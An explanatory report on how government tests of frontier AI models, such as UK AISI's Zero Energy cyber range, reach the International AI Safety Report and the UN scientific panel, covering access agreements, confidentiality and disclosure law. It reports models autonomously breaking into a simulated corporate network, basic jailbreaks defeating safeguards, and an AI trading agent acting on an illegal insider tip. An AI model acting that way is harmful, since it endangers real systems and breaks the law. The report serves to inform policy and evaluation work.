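# How government test results on frontier AI models reach the International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

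## Who tests frontier models for governments, and who writes the international assessments

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Several governments have set up technical bodies to test these models for potentially dangerous capabilities, often before the public can use them. Most of these bodies are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes. Two groups of experts summarise the science of advanced AI for governments. One writes the International AI Safety Report, and the other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both groups review existing research and run no tests of their own, so what they can tell governments about a model test depends on what the institute that ran it, or the company that built the model, discloses.

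The first institute and the first international assessment both came out of the UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) there. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (AISI, 2024) describes the institute as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. According to AISI, the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration also agreed to an international review of the scientific literature on AI risk. Only 11 countries, along with the leading developers, agreed to collaborate on testing, so most of the governments that agreed to the review made no commitment on testing.

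### One test from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), known as the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, published the results of a test called Zero Energy. The institute's October 2024 post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, describes its general procedure, though some details have probably changed since. Together, the test and the post give a fairly full account of how a government test runs.

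UK AISI starts from a risk when it decides what to test. In 2024 it worked on four areas: misuse (chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks), effects on people and society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of developers' safeguards. Staff then work out how a capability they can measure, such as writing a certain sort of code, could lead to harm, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The institute used the interim version of the International AI Safety Report to help decide which risks were critical, so the report has influenced what the institute tests. UK AISI could not test every new model, so it chose models by their estimated risk, based on the computing power used to train them and how widely people would be able to use them.

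The tests use several kinds of task. The simplest are sets of questions that a computer can mark. Others have experts interact with the model for hours, compare people working with and without its help, or give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work alone. Zero Energy, an example of the last kind, is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. It imitates the systems of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. The model starts on a machine with network access but no login details, and has to recover the stored, scrambled form of the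 administrator's password in the research part. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The Jakarta Post covered the range under the headline *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It took five months to design, build and secure the range.

UK AISI meant Zero Energy to be its hardest hacking test yet and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Before a model arrives, the institute's staff write down the method, the scoring rules and a draft of the results report, including the headline statements they expect to make, and senior researchers approve it all.

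The institute then needs access to the model, which only the developer can grant for a pre-deployment test (one done before public release). UK AISI asks for a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch off other safeguards, and regular talks with the developer's own testers. It also wants assurances that the developer will not log the test questions. Inside the institute, each company and each pre-deployment exercise has a code name, and only staff on a named list may see the material.

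Tests can take anywhere from hours to weeks. In the 2024 scheme, automated checks took a few days. A worrying result led to one or two weeks of closer testing and then, if needed, several weeks of probing by experts. In Zero Energy, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The earlier GPT-6 Astra solved every run it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

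Scoring was easy here because a model either recovers the password data or does not. Open-ended written answers are harder to score, so a second language model marks them using a guide written by specialists, and the institute checks those marks against human ones.

UK AISI described the 12 out of 12 result as a floor, because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human helper might improve it. That seems right about the models' ability, but the range was also easier than a real target. Help Net Security reports that it had no human defenders, that one important Windows protection was switched off, and that a router fault let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. A summary that gave only the score would omit these qualifications.

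The developer and the government get the results before anyone else. UK AISI aims to report to the company before a model is released, though it is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for the decision to release. In this case, according to the Turkish news report *GPT-6.2 Astra'dan 'ürküten' başarı* (Mynet), the prime minister had the findings before he spoke about AI on the Monday, the day before they were published. The public got them about two weeks after OpenAI had put the model on general release. Many results are never published. The institute said in 2024 that it would publish only a selection, leaving out proprietary and security-sensitive material.

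### The institutes and their network

The US counterpart of UK AISI has had three names. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*. The center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, whose official page for it is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest change seems to date from autumn 2026. President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk pledges SpaceXSI rebrand after Trump's executive order*, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* used the new name on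 12 October.

The center tests American and foreign models, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased advanced models. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) found in November that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told AP that staff had begun to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could be softened to suit industry, while others think the move could bring the center more prominence and money. The center may hold many results that reviewers cannot find in the public literature.

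Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore each have an AI safety institute. France has a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), and the European Commission takes part in international work through its AI Office. These bodies and their counterparts in Australia, Kenya, the UK and the US belong to a network that began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK institute, the US center and the network all dropped the word "safety" from their names within a ten-month period.

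The network works mostly on testing methods. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed a first guide to good practice for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers by individual members. In its paper, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as they can about aims and methods, while holding back details such as weapons-related test questions and ways round a model's safeguards. Joint testing has involved fewer members. The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. AISI records that they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their reports in November and December of that year.

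### The two assessments

The International AI Safety Report is the literature review agreed at Bletchley. The UK government commissions it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and winner of the Turing Award, chairs it. More than 100 independent experts wrote the second edition, according to the Report's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026). An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations helps set the scope and reviews drafts, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. The secretariat sits inside UK AISI, which also runs the tests, but that does not by itself give the authors access to unpublished results.

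The UN General Assembly established the scientific panel separately on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, following up a commitment in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, according to the United Nations. Its 40 experts are to assess the evidence on AI for all member states. Bengio co-chairs this body too, alongside the journalist Maria Ressa. The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven areas that the report covers, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. Tests of frontier models are a small part of this range of subjects.

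### Six kinds of evidence

Either group can cite six kinds of evidence about the abilities and risks of AI models. They differ in who did the work and who made it public.

1. A government test of a named model. In May 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

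2. Government results that an institute has pooled or published without model names. UK AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models and found that accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, without saying which models it had used.

3. Research papers by institute staff. The French institute's 2026 paper on what evaluators should put first when time and computing power are short is one. It advises them to settle which decision a test will inform before they run it.

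4. A developer's account of a government test. The usual place for this is a system card, the developer's own published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. A company statement can do the same job: after Zero Energy, OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one had tighter cyber safeguards, as Mynet reported.

5. A developer's own tests. OpenAI said in December 2025 that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% on a set of hacking challenges, against 27% for GPT-5 that August, according to ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create 'High' Cyber Threats*.

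6. Tests by academics or independent evaluators. METR, a nonprofit research group, found that the length of software task that AI can complete had doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks in February 2026 was 4.7 months, so two organisations with different tasks arrived at similar figures.

An assessment can cite the same government test directly or indirectly. If it cites UK AISI's own report on Zero Energy, it is citing a government test of a named model, and readers can check the router fault and the missing defenders in that report. If it takes the result from an OpenAI document, the citation is indirect, because it relies on a summary by the company whose model was tested. Taking a government result from an earlier assessment is also an indirect citation.

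A test published on a government website isn't necessarily a government test. UK AISI published a demonstration from the Bletchley summit that the independent group Apollo Research had developed, in which an AI trading agent acted on an illegal insider tip 70% of the time. Similarly, a staff paper on method, like the French one, may contain no test results.

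## 2023 to 2024: the testing agreements and what they keep confidential

UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a company, so developers that have given it models before release have all done so voluntarily. The US center also relies on voluntary access. In a testing agreement, a developer grants an institute access and the two agree on what each may disclose. The UK and US governments have announced many of these agreements but published few of their terms.

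### How the institutes got access

The first promises of access date from the Bletchley summit. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the UK institute evaluate their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*. This was one of several voluntary commitments the UK had secured before the summit. Each company still had to agree the practical details with the institute, such as which version of a model it would hand over and for how long.

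In February 2024 AISI announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. In April Politico reported that OpenAI had not yet given the institute a model before release, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without a prior UK test. Google DeepMind had come closest, by letting the institute test its Gemini models before their full release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a good idea but very hard to put into practice. AISI's announcement and Politico's report are consistent if the institute's earliest tests were mostly of Google's models, though the institute did not say so. When it published its first results in May, it identified the models by colour instead of name, and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know whether it had tested the companies' latest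 versions.

Access improved over the rest of the year. AISI had carried out several pre-deployment tests by October. *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reported that it had tested 16 models by mid-November. Officials attributed the companies' cooperation to the institute's standing as "world leading". They wanted to work with more companies and expected the government's promised legislation to make this easier, but the tests were still voluntary nearly two years later.

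On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced that Anthropic and OpenAI had each signed a memorandum of understanding. Each company would give the institute its major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute would also work with each company on research into measuring and reducing risks, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies jointly with its UK counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding. Joint UK and US tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 followed before the end of the year.

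NIST does not appear to have published the memoranda, so its summary is the main public account of what the companies agreed to. The summary does not specify who approves a public report of a test or whether a company can object to one.

### Changes to the terms in 2025 and 2026

The UK government has published more than the US, but mostly on subjects other than testing. During 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, published the full text of three memoranda with developers. Each is a broad partnership document about public services, science and economic growth, with a short passage on security.

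In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), signed in February, the two sides agree to continue Anthropic's research collaboration with the institute on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published in July, the partnership "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind makes the most specific promise, in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), published in December and valid for 36 months. The company agrees to give the institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on signs of accelerating progress, economic effects and new security risks.

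None of the three has any term on publishing test results, and none is legally binding. All three allow for separate binding agreements. The Google text refers to "any existing or future binding agreements". This wording is common in legal documents and doesn't prove that such contracts exist, but companies would be unlikely to hand over unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards off, without a binding nondisclosure agreement. If such contracts exist, they probably contain the terms that matter most for publication.

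The institute and Google DeepMind signed a separate research memorandum on the same day in December. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes sharing data and ideas and publishing jointly. The first topics were how to monitor a model's written reasoning and how AI affects the economy. Google DeepMind (2025) also lists the social and emotional effects of AI systems on their users. Joint papers on these subjects would add to the public literature but would not disclose the results of pre-deployment tests.

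In the US, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It also said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies the earlier partners as Anthropic and OpenAI, and adds that CAISI had no permanent basis in law because Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide one.

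The official summary shows that the testing is for the government. Evaluators from across the government may take part, the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and one stated aim is "a clear understanding in government" of what AI can do. The center did not say which terms it had changed, and it mentioned no commitment to publish.

Four weeks later President Trump signed an order that moved part of this work towards the security agencies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, calls for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted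 partners", subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. Officials are to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, while NIST, the parent of the testing center, is only consulted. The order rules out its use to create a compulsory licence for new models.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August and told a handful of companies that it would not publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Companies outside the briefing worried that firms would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for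 its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

In September the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US had tested them, according to Politico reporting relayed in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official told Politico that the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

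Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. It said that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. In *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, ITPro could not confirm the company's reason. According to the Financial Times, British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

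The request fits the sequence in the June order if the White House counts UK AISI as one of the "trusted partners" that must wait. It fits less well with the April 2024 agreement between the UK and US institutes, which AISI described as covering shared access to models as well as joint tests. OpenAI still gave UK AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year. Whether the US reviewed that model first is not public.

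| | UK AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with an announced agreement | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Text of the agreements | Three general memoranda in full; no detailed testing contract | Official summaries only |
| Volume of testing | 16 models by November 2024 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| Full list of models tested | Not public | Not public |
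| Who can block or edit a public report | Not public | Not public |

The last two gaps are the most serious for anyone reviewing the evidence. If the institute has published no result for a model, a reviewer can't tell whether it never tested the model, chose not to publish, or had agreed not to.

### Five reasons for withholding a result

Developers and governments have several reasons to keep a test result confidential, and some last much longer than others. The contracts are not public, so the evidence on who decides what stays confidential comes partly from the institutes' stated policies and partly from who holds the information.

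Trade secrets include how a developer trained its model, what data it used and how the model works inside. Evaluators may learn some of this when they talk to the company's staff. The developer makes the initial claim that something is a secret, because it knows what its competitors lack. These details can stay secret after the model's release, since customers can use a model for years without finding out how the company made it. The claim to secrecy is much weaker for a test score, because once a model is on sale, a competitor can buy access and run a similar test.

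Details of an unreleased model, such as its name, abilities and launch date, are sensitive mostly because of timing. The developer controls this too, since it sets the launch date. The reason for confidentiality usually ends on release, as it did with Zero Energy, but not always. CAISI often receives versions with reduced or removed safeguards that the public never gets to use, so a developer could argue that the results describe a different product. If a company abandons a model that CAISI tested before release, the release that would usually end the confidentiality never happens.

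The reason for keeping hazardous biological or cyber details confidential is different, because they can do harm no matter who made the model. A test might produce corrected laboratory instructions or a working attack on real software. The institute has to judge what to withhold, presumably with advice from security agencies, although a developer can also cut such details from its own report. If anything, the model's release strengthens the case for confidentiality, since more people could then use the model to repeat the steps. Details of a software flaw are an exception, because they do little harm once users have installed a fix. An institute can still publish how often a model completed an attack without publishing the commands.

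Test questions lose their value if developers can see them, because a company that trained a model on the questions, even by accident, would raise the model's score without making it more capable. AISI therefore keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. The institute decides what to disclose, and the questions still need to be confidential after a model is released because the institute will want to use them to test the next one. It could publish them when it retires the test, except for any that are hazardous in themselves.

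National security is the broadest reason for confidentiality and the hardest for outsiders to check. The government alone decides what to classify. Under the June 2026 order, even the method for deciding which models are dangerous enough to review is part of a classified process. A government might classify a score that reveals a weakness in its own networks or an ability it hopes to use. A classified result stays secret until officials declassify it, even if the model is on sale, and by then the model may be obsolete.

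A reviewer can count on a model's release to remove only one of these five barriers. But the other four mostly protect details. A headline result and a description of the test's main limits could often be published without revealing those details, except where the government has classified the result itself.

### Disclosure law in the UK, the US and the EU

Anyone can ask a UK public authority for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. A request to the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) would now go to the Cabinet Office, which the institute joined after the 2025 memoranda. The authority decides first, the requester can complain to the Information Commissioner, and either side can appeal to a tribunal. A developer may argue against disclosure but cannot veto it.

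Several exemptions could apply to a test result. Section 43 protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Section 24 covers national security, and a minister can certify that the exemption is needed. Under both, the authority must still release the information unless the public interest favours withholding it. Section 23 covers anything that came from the intelligence agencies or relates to them, with no public interest test. Those agencies include GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre helped with Zero Energy.

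Section 41 protects information that an authority obtained from someone else in confidence, which would include a developer's technical documents. It applies less clearly to a score that the institute produced itself. The Information Tribunal has also held that terms negotiated between an authority and a company do not normally count as "obtained" from the company. The outcome of a request for the text of a testing agreement would therefore probably depend on whether disclosure would harm commercial interests or national security.

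In a comparable dispute, ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner upheld the government's refusal to release some records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. DSIT had released other records but withheld these, citing commercial interests and section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs. The case did not concern testing. Arguably, the public interest in learning about a dangerous capability is stronger than in learning about an investment, but the security grounds for refusing are also stronger.

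The US Freedom of Information Act works in a similar way. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from a person or company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. A nondisclosure clause in a testing agreement can therefore help the material qualify for Exemption 4. The agency decides whether to release the material, but it normally has to notify the company first, and the company can sue to stop the release. An official who discloses trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime.

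As in the UK, a score that government staff produced is harder to fit under this exemption than a document the company supplied. In the US, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) between a federal laboratory and a company could protect some of these scores. By statute, the laboratory may not disclose the company's confidential commercial information. It may also keep results of the joint work confidential for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential had the company supplied them. Under a CRADA, the center could therefore refuse a request for some of its own findings long after a model's release.

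Without the texts of the testing agreements, outsiders can't tell whether the five-year protection is available. NIST required members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a much larger group of companies and universities, to sign CRADAs. But it called the 2024 documents with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding, and the center's 2026 announcement refers only to "agreements".

The European Commission, by contrast, can compel access. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows its AI Office to require a developer to provide access to a general-purpose model, and to evaluate the model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. When handling information they obtain, the Commission, national market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act must follow Article 78. It requires them to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, including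 source code, as well as public and national security and the Act's inspections and investigations.

Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it. It sets no end date for confidentiality, and releasing a model does not lift it. The article makes exceptions for warnings and for exchanges between authorities, and it allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under a suitable confidentiality arrangement. It does not bind UK AISI or the US center, and it does not create a way to pass results to an international scientific panel.

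### What confidentiality buys

The argument for confidentiality is that governments would otherwise learn much less. Without legal powers, an institute has to persuade a company to hand over its most valuable product before launch, preferably with the safeguards off. Few companies would agree if a competitor could read the findings a week later. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how staff search for weaknesses in the safeguards of leading systems so that developers can strengthen them. Some of this work has to stay confidential for a time, because publishing a weakness before the developer fixes it would help attackers.

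The history gives this argument some support. Companies gave little access in the spring of 2024, when they had made only a general pledge, and much more once they had signed agreements. But over the same period, the models became more dangerous, the institutes became more skilled, and companies gained stronger reasons to stay on good terms with governments. Anthropic renegotiated its US testing agreement while it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware. It is hard to say how much of the access was due to confidentiality alone.

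Critics reply that this arrangement gives the developer control of the public record. The company decides whether to offer a model, which version to offer and when. It can describe the test in its own system card, and the institute may be unable to correct that account without disclosing information it promised to keep secret. Even if no one uses a veto, an institute that needs a company's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing that company.

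Zero Energy is some evidence against the strongest version of this complaint, since UK AISI published an alarming result and named the models. But a very high score on a hacking test can serve as an advertisement as well as a warning. A finding that plainly hurt a developer's business, published by an institute over the developer's objection, would be more reassuring, but no such case is on record among the agreements described here.

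The events of September 2026 weaken both sides of the argument. UK AISI had years of confidential cooperation with Anthropic and still did not get Mythos 5.1, so confidentiality doesn't guarantee access. The obstacle seems to have come at least partly from the White House, so developers aren't the only ones who control what outsiders learn. Critics of the American framework worry about the government more than the companies. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the framework amounted to a "de facto licensing regime". *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, argues that outsiders can't rule out favouritism when the evaluators, criteria and reasoning are secret.

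The EU's rules suggest that legal powers would not eliminate the problem. The Commission can demand access to a model but must still keep much of what it learns confidential. The advantage of such powers is that a public authority, bound by published rules, decides what to release without fear of losing access to the next model.

The same commentary proposes restricting only the details that would help an attacker and publishing the rest, including the evaluation criteria and the definition of a covered model. This seems right, and an institute could also publish a list of the released models it has tested and the clause in each agreement that governs publication. Neither would expose a trade secret, a dangerous method or a test question. Companies might resist the list because it would draw attention to tests with no published result, but reviewers would learn from it which results exist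 and whom to ask for them.

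## January 2025: government test results in the first International AI Safety Report

Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the synthesis agreed at Bletchley, came out in January 2025 and was the work of 96 experts. By then the UK and US institutes had published three main sets of test results: one on models whose names UK AISI withheld, one on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1. Two of the three appeared before the authors stopped writing, but the report's chapters on what AI can do and how people could misuse it cite only the set on unnamed models.

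The scores are long out of date, but they still matter because this is the earliest case where anyone can compare what the institutes published with what an international assessment used.

### What the institutes had published

UK AISI ran the first of these tests in April 2024 on five language models from major labs. It called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. According to UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*, they were already publicly available, so these weren't pre-deployment tests. The tests covered chemistry and biology, hacking, the ability to carry out tasks alone, and the strength of each model's safeguards.

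For chemistry and biology, AISI used more than 600 private questions written by experts. Human experts answered the same questions with web search and up to an hour, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts, one did slightly worse, and the fifth gave many incomplete or only partly correct answers. The model called Purple beat the experts on some topics.

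The models did less well on the other tests in UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). Several could solve simple hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with ones meant for university students. Two completed short tasks alone, such as simple software problems, but could not plan and carry out more complex ones. Basic jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) worked on all five models, and some gave harmful answers even when nobody had tried to get round their safeguards.

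The models were already public, so the usual reasons for confidentiality don't fully explain why UK AISI withheld their names. The institute may have wanted to avoid publicly ranking companies whose next models it hoped to get access to. Without the names, outsiders couldn't match a score to a model or check whether a later version did better. The number of models is also slightly unclear, because AISI wrote in October that it had reported results for four.

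The joint tests with the US institute, then called US AISI, produced much fuller reports. Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their technical report on 19 November. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They were joint only in a loose sense. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results are for Anthropic model* (2024) noted that the two institutes had run "separate but complementary tests", and apparently only the US results covered biology. The report is more than 45 pages long. An appendix helps outsiders judge the scoring by giving the instructions for the automated grader that US AISI used in its safeguards tests.

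In *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy found the results for biology and safeguards alarming. It highlighted how the model performed when testers gave it bioinformatics tools, which a test of written questions alone would not have measured.

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their report on it later that month. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. They specified that they tested "a version of" o1, so their scores may not apply exactly to the model that customers got. The report also has a section on how UK AISI could improve its software tests.

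The developers' own documents were a poor substitute for these reports. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* acknowledged the joint testing in a sentence that gave no results. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) was more explicit, stating that the two institutes had tested a version of the model but that their evaluations were "not included in this report".

At least one earlier test was even harder for outsiders to follow. In June 2024 Anthropic disclosed that UK AISI had tested a "near-final" version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its US counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, speculates that the institute received only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. Outsiders had little other evidence. UK AISI had tested 16 models by mid-November, but the three published sets of results cover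 at most seven of them, only two by name.

### What the report cited

The International AI Safety Report numbers its references in order of first citation, so a reference's number shows which chapter cites it first. The first 595 come from the chapter on capabilities, the sections on malicious use, reliability and bias, and the start of the section on loss of control. These parts include the main discussions of biology, hacking and software, three of the institutes' subjects, but not the later chapter on risk management, which discusses safeguards.

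The count below covers those 595 references, each counted once and classified by its publisher and title. Company and academic papers have no sharp line between a test and other research, so for those the table counts only the documents that are easiest to identify.

| Kind of evidence | Number among the first 595 references |
|---|---|
| Government test of a named model | 0 |
| Government results without model names | 1 (UK AISI's May 2024 results) |
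| Institute paper on methods | 1 (UK AISI's approach to evaluations) |
| Developer's document that mentions a government test | At least 1 (Anthropic's model card for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Developer's own tests | 8 other system cards or model cards, plus many papers |
| Tests by academics or independent evaluators | 4 from METR and its predecessor, plus many academic papers |

The report's one government test result is reference 425, in the section on biological and chemical attacks. The references just before it concern drug development, large-scale production of microbes and inhaled particles, and the one after it is Anthropic's review of its own safety policy. The report therefore seems to cite the UK results towards the end of its discussion, after the practical obstacles to turning a design into a weapon.

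The same UK post also had results on hacking, but the section on cyberattacks does not cite them or any other government test of a model's hacking ability. That section comes before the one on biology, so the post would have a lower reference number if the cyberattack section had cited it. The section relies on universities and companies instead. One run of ten references includes six academic papers and three company projects that build or test AI systems for hacking. One of the academic papers, from October 2024, tested o1. Its authors include Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, who was also in the report's writing group.

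Anthropic's model card is a weak example of an indirect citation, because the International AI Safety Report presumably cites it as an example of a general-purpose model and not for its sentence about UK AISI. The card is the fifth reference in the list, in a run of eleven documents about different companies' models.

The International AI Safety Report uses an asterisk to mark company sources, meaning reports by for-profit AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors at such companies. More than 120 of the 595 references, about a fifth, have an asterisk, while two come from the institutes. Much of the company material is ordinary research, and companies published far more than the institutes did, so the gap is not evidence that the authors preferred company sources. But it does mean that the evidence available to them on a recent model was often the developer's own.

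### The cut-off and the missing Claude test

Bengio gives 5 December 2024 as the end of the writing period, which was also the cut-off for new research. The joint report on o1 came too late to be included, since OpenAI released the model that same day. The joint report on Claude had come out 16 days earlier, so it could have been included.

Sixteen days is a short time for a document reviewed by people from governments, companies and civil society, but the report did include other late material. The biology section cites a preprint, dated 2 December, on screening orders for synthetic DNA. One of the preprint's authors, Nicole Wheeler, was in the report's writing group, which probably explains its late inclusion. The capabilities chapter cites a November METR paper that compares AI agents with human experts at AI research.

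It's also likely that someone involved in the report knew about the Claude test. UK AISI ran the secretariat together with Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec. An official from the US Commerce Department, the parent department of US AISI, sat on the advisory panel. Anthropic was one of the industry reviewers. All the parties to the test therefore had some link to the report, though the same people may not have worked on both.

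Two explanations seem more plausible. The authors may have settled the relevant sections by mid-November and reopened them only for papers they already knew, or they may have judged that a test of one more model would not change their general conclusions. That judgment would be a reasonable editorial choice, because a broad synthesis has to leave out a great deal.

As an exception to the cut-off, Bengio described two later developments in a note at the front: early results for OpenAI's unreleased o3 model, and the January release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wrote that o3 had done significantly better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, but warned that there was no public information about its real-world abilities.

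The note does not mention the government test of o1, which the institutes published in the same month that OpenAI announced o3. Bengio had a good reason to choose o3, because its scores suggested that AI was advancing faster than the report assumed. Still, the report made an exception to its cut-off for a company's early results on a model that nobody outside the company could use, but not for a government test of a released model.

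### From a test result to a sentence

The chemistry and biology result from May 2024 shows how details disappear at each stage. UK AISI knew which models and versions it had tested and what every question was, but it left all of that out when it published. The public could still learn that the tests covered five models and more than 600 questions, how the human experts had worked, and that the models differed a good deal.

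The January 2025 executive summary is much more general. In it, Bengio and his co-authors write that recent AI systems had shown "some ability to provide instructions and troubleshooting guidance" for reproducing known biological and chemical weapons. The sentence doesn't include the model, the tester, the date, the number of attempts or a margin of error, and the executive summary has no reference numbers to follow.

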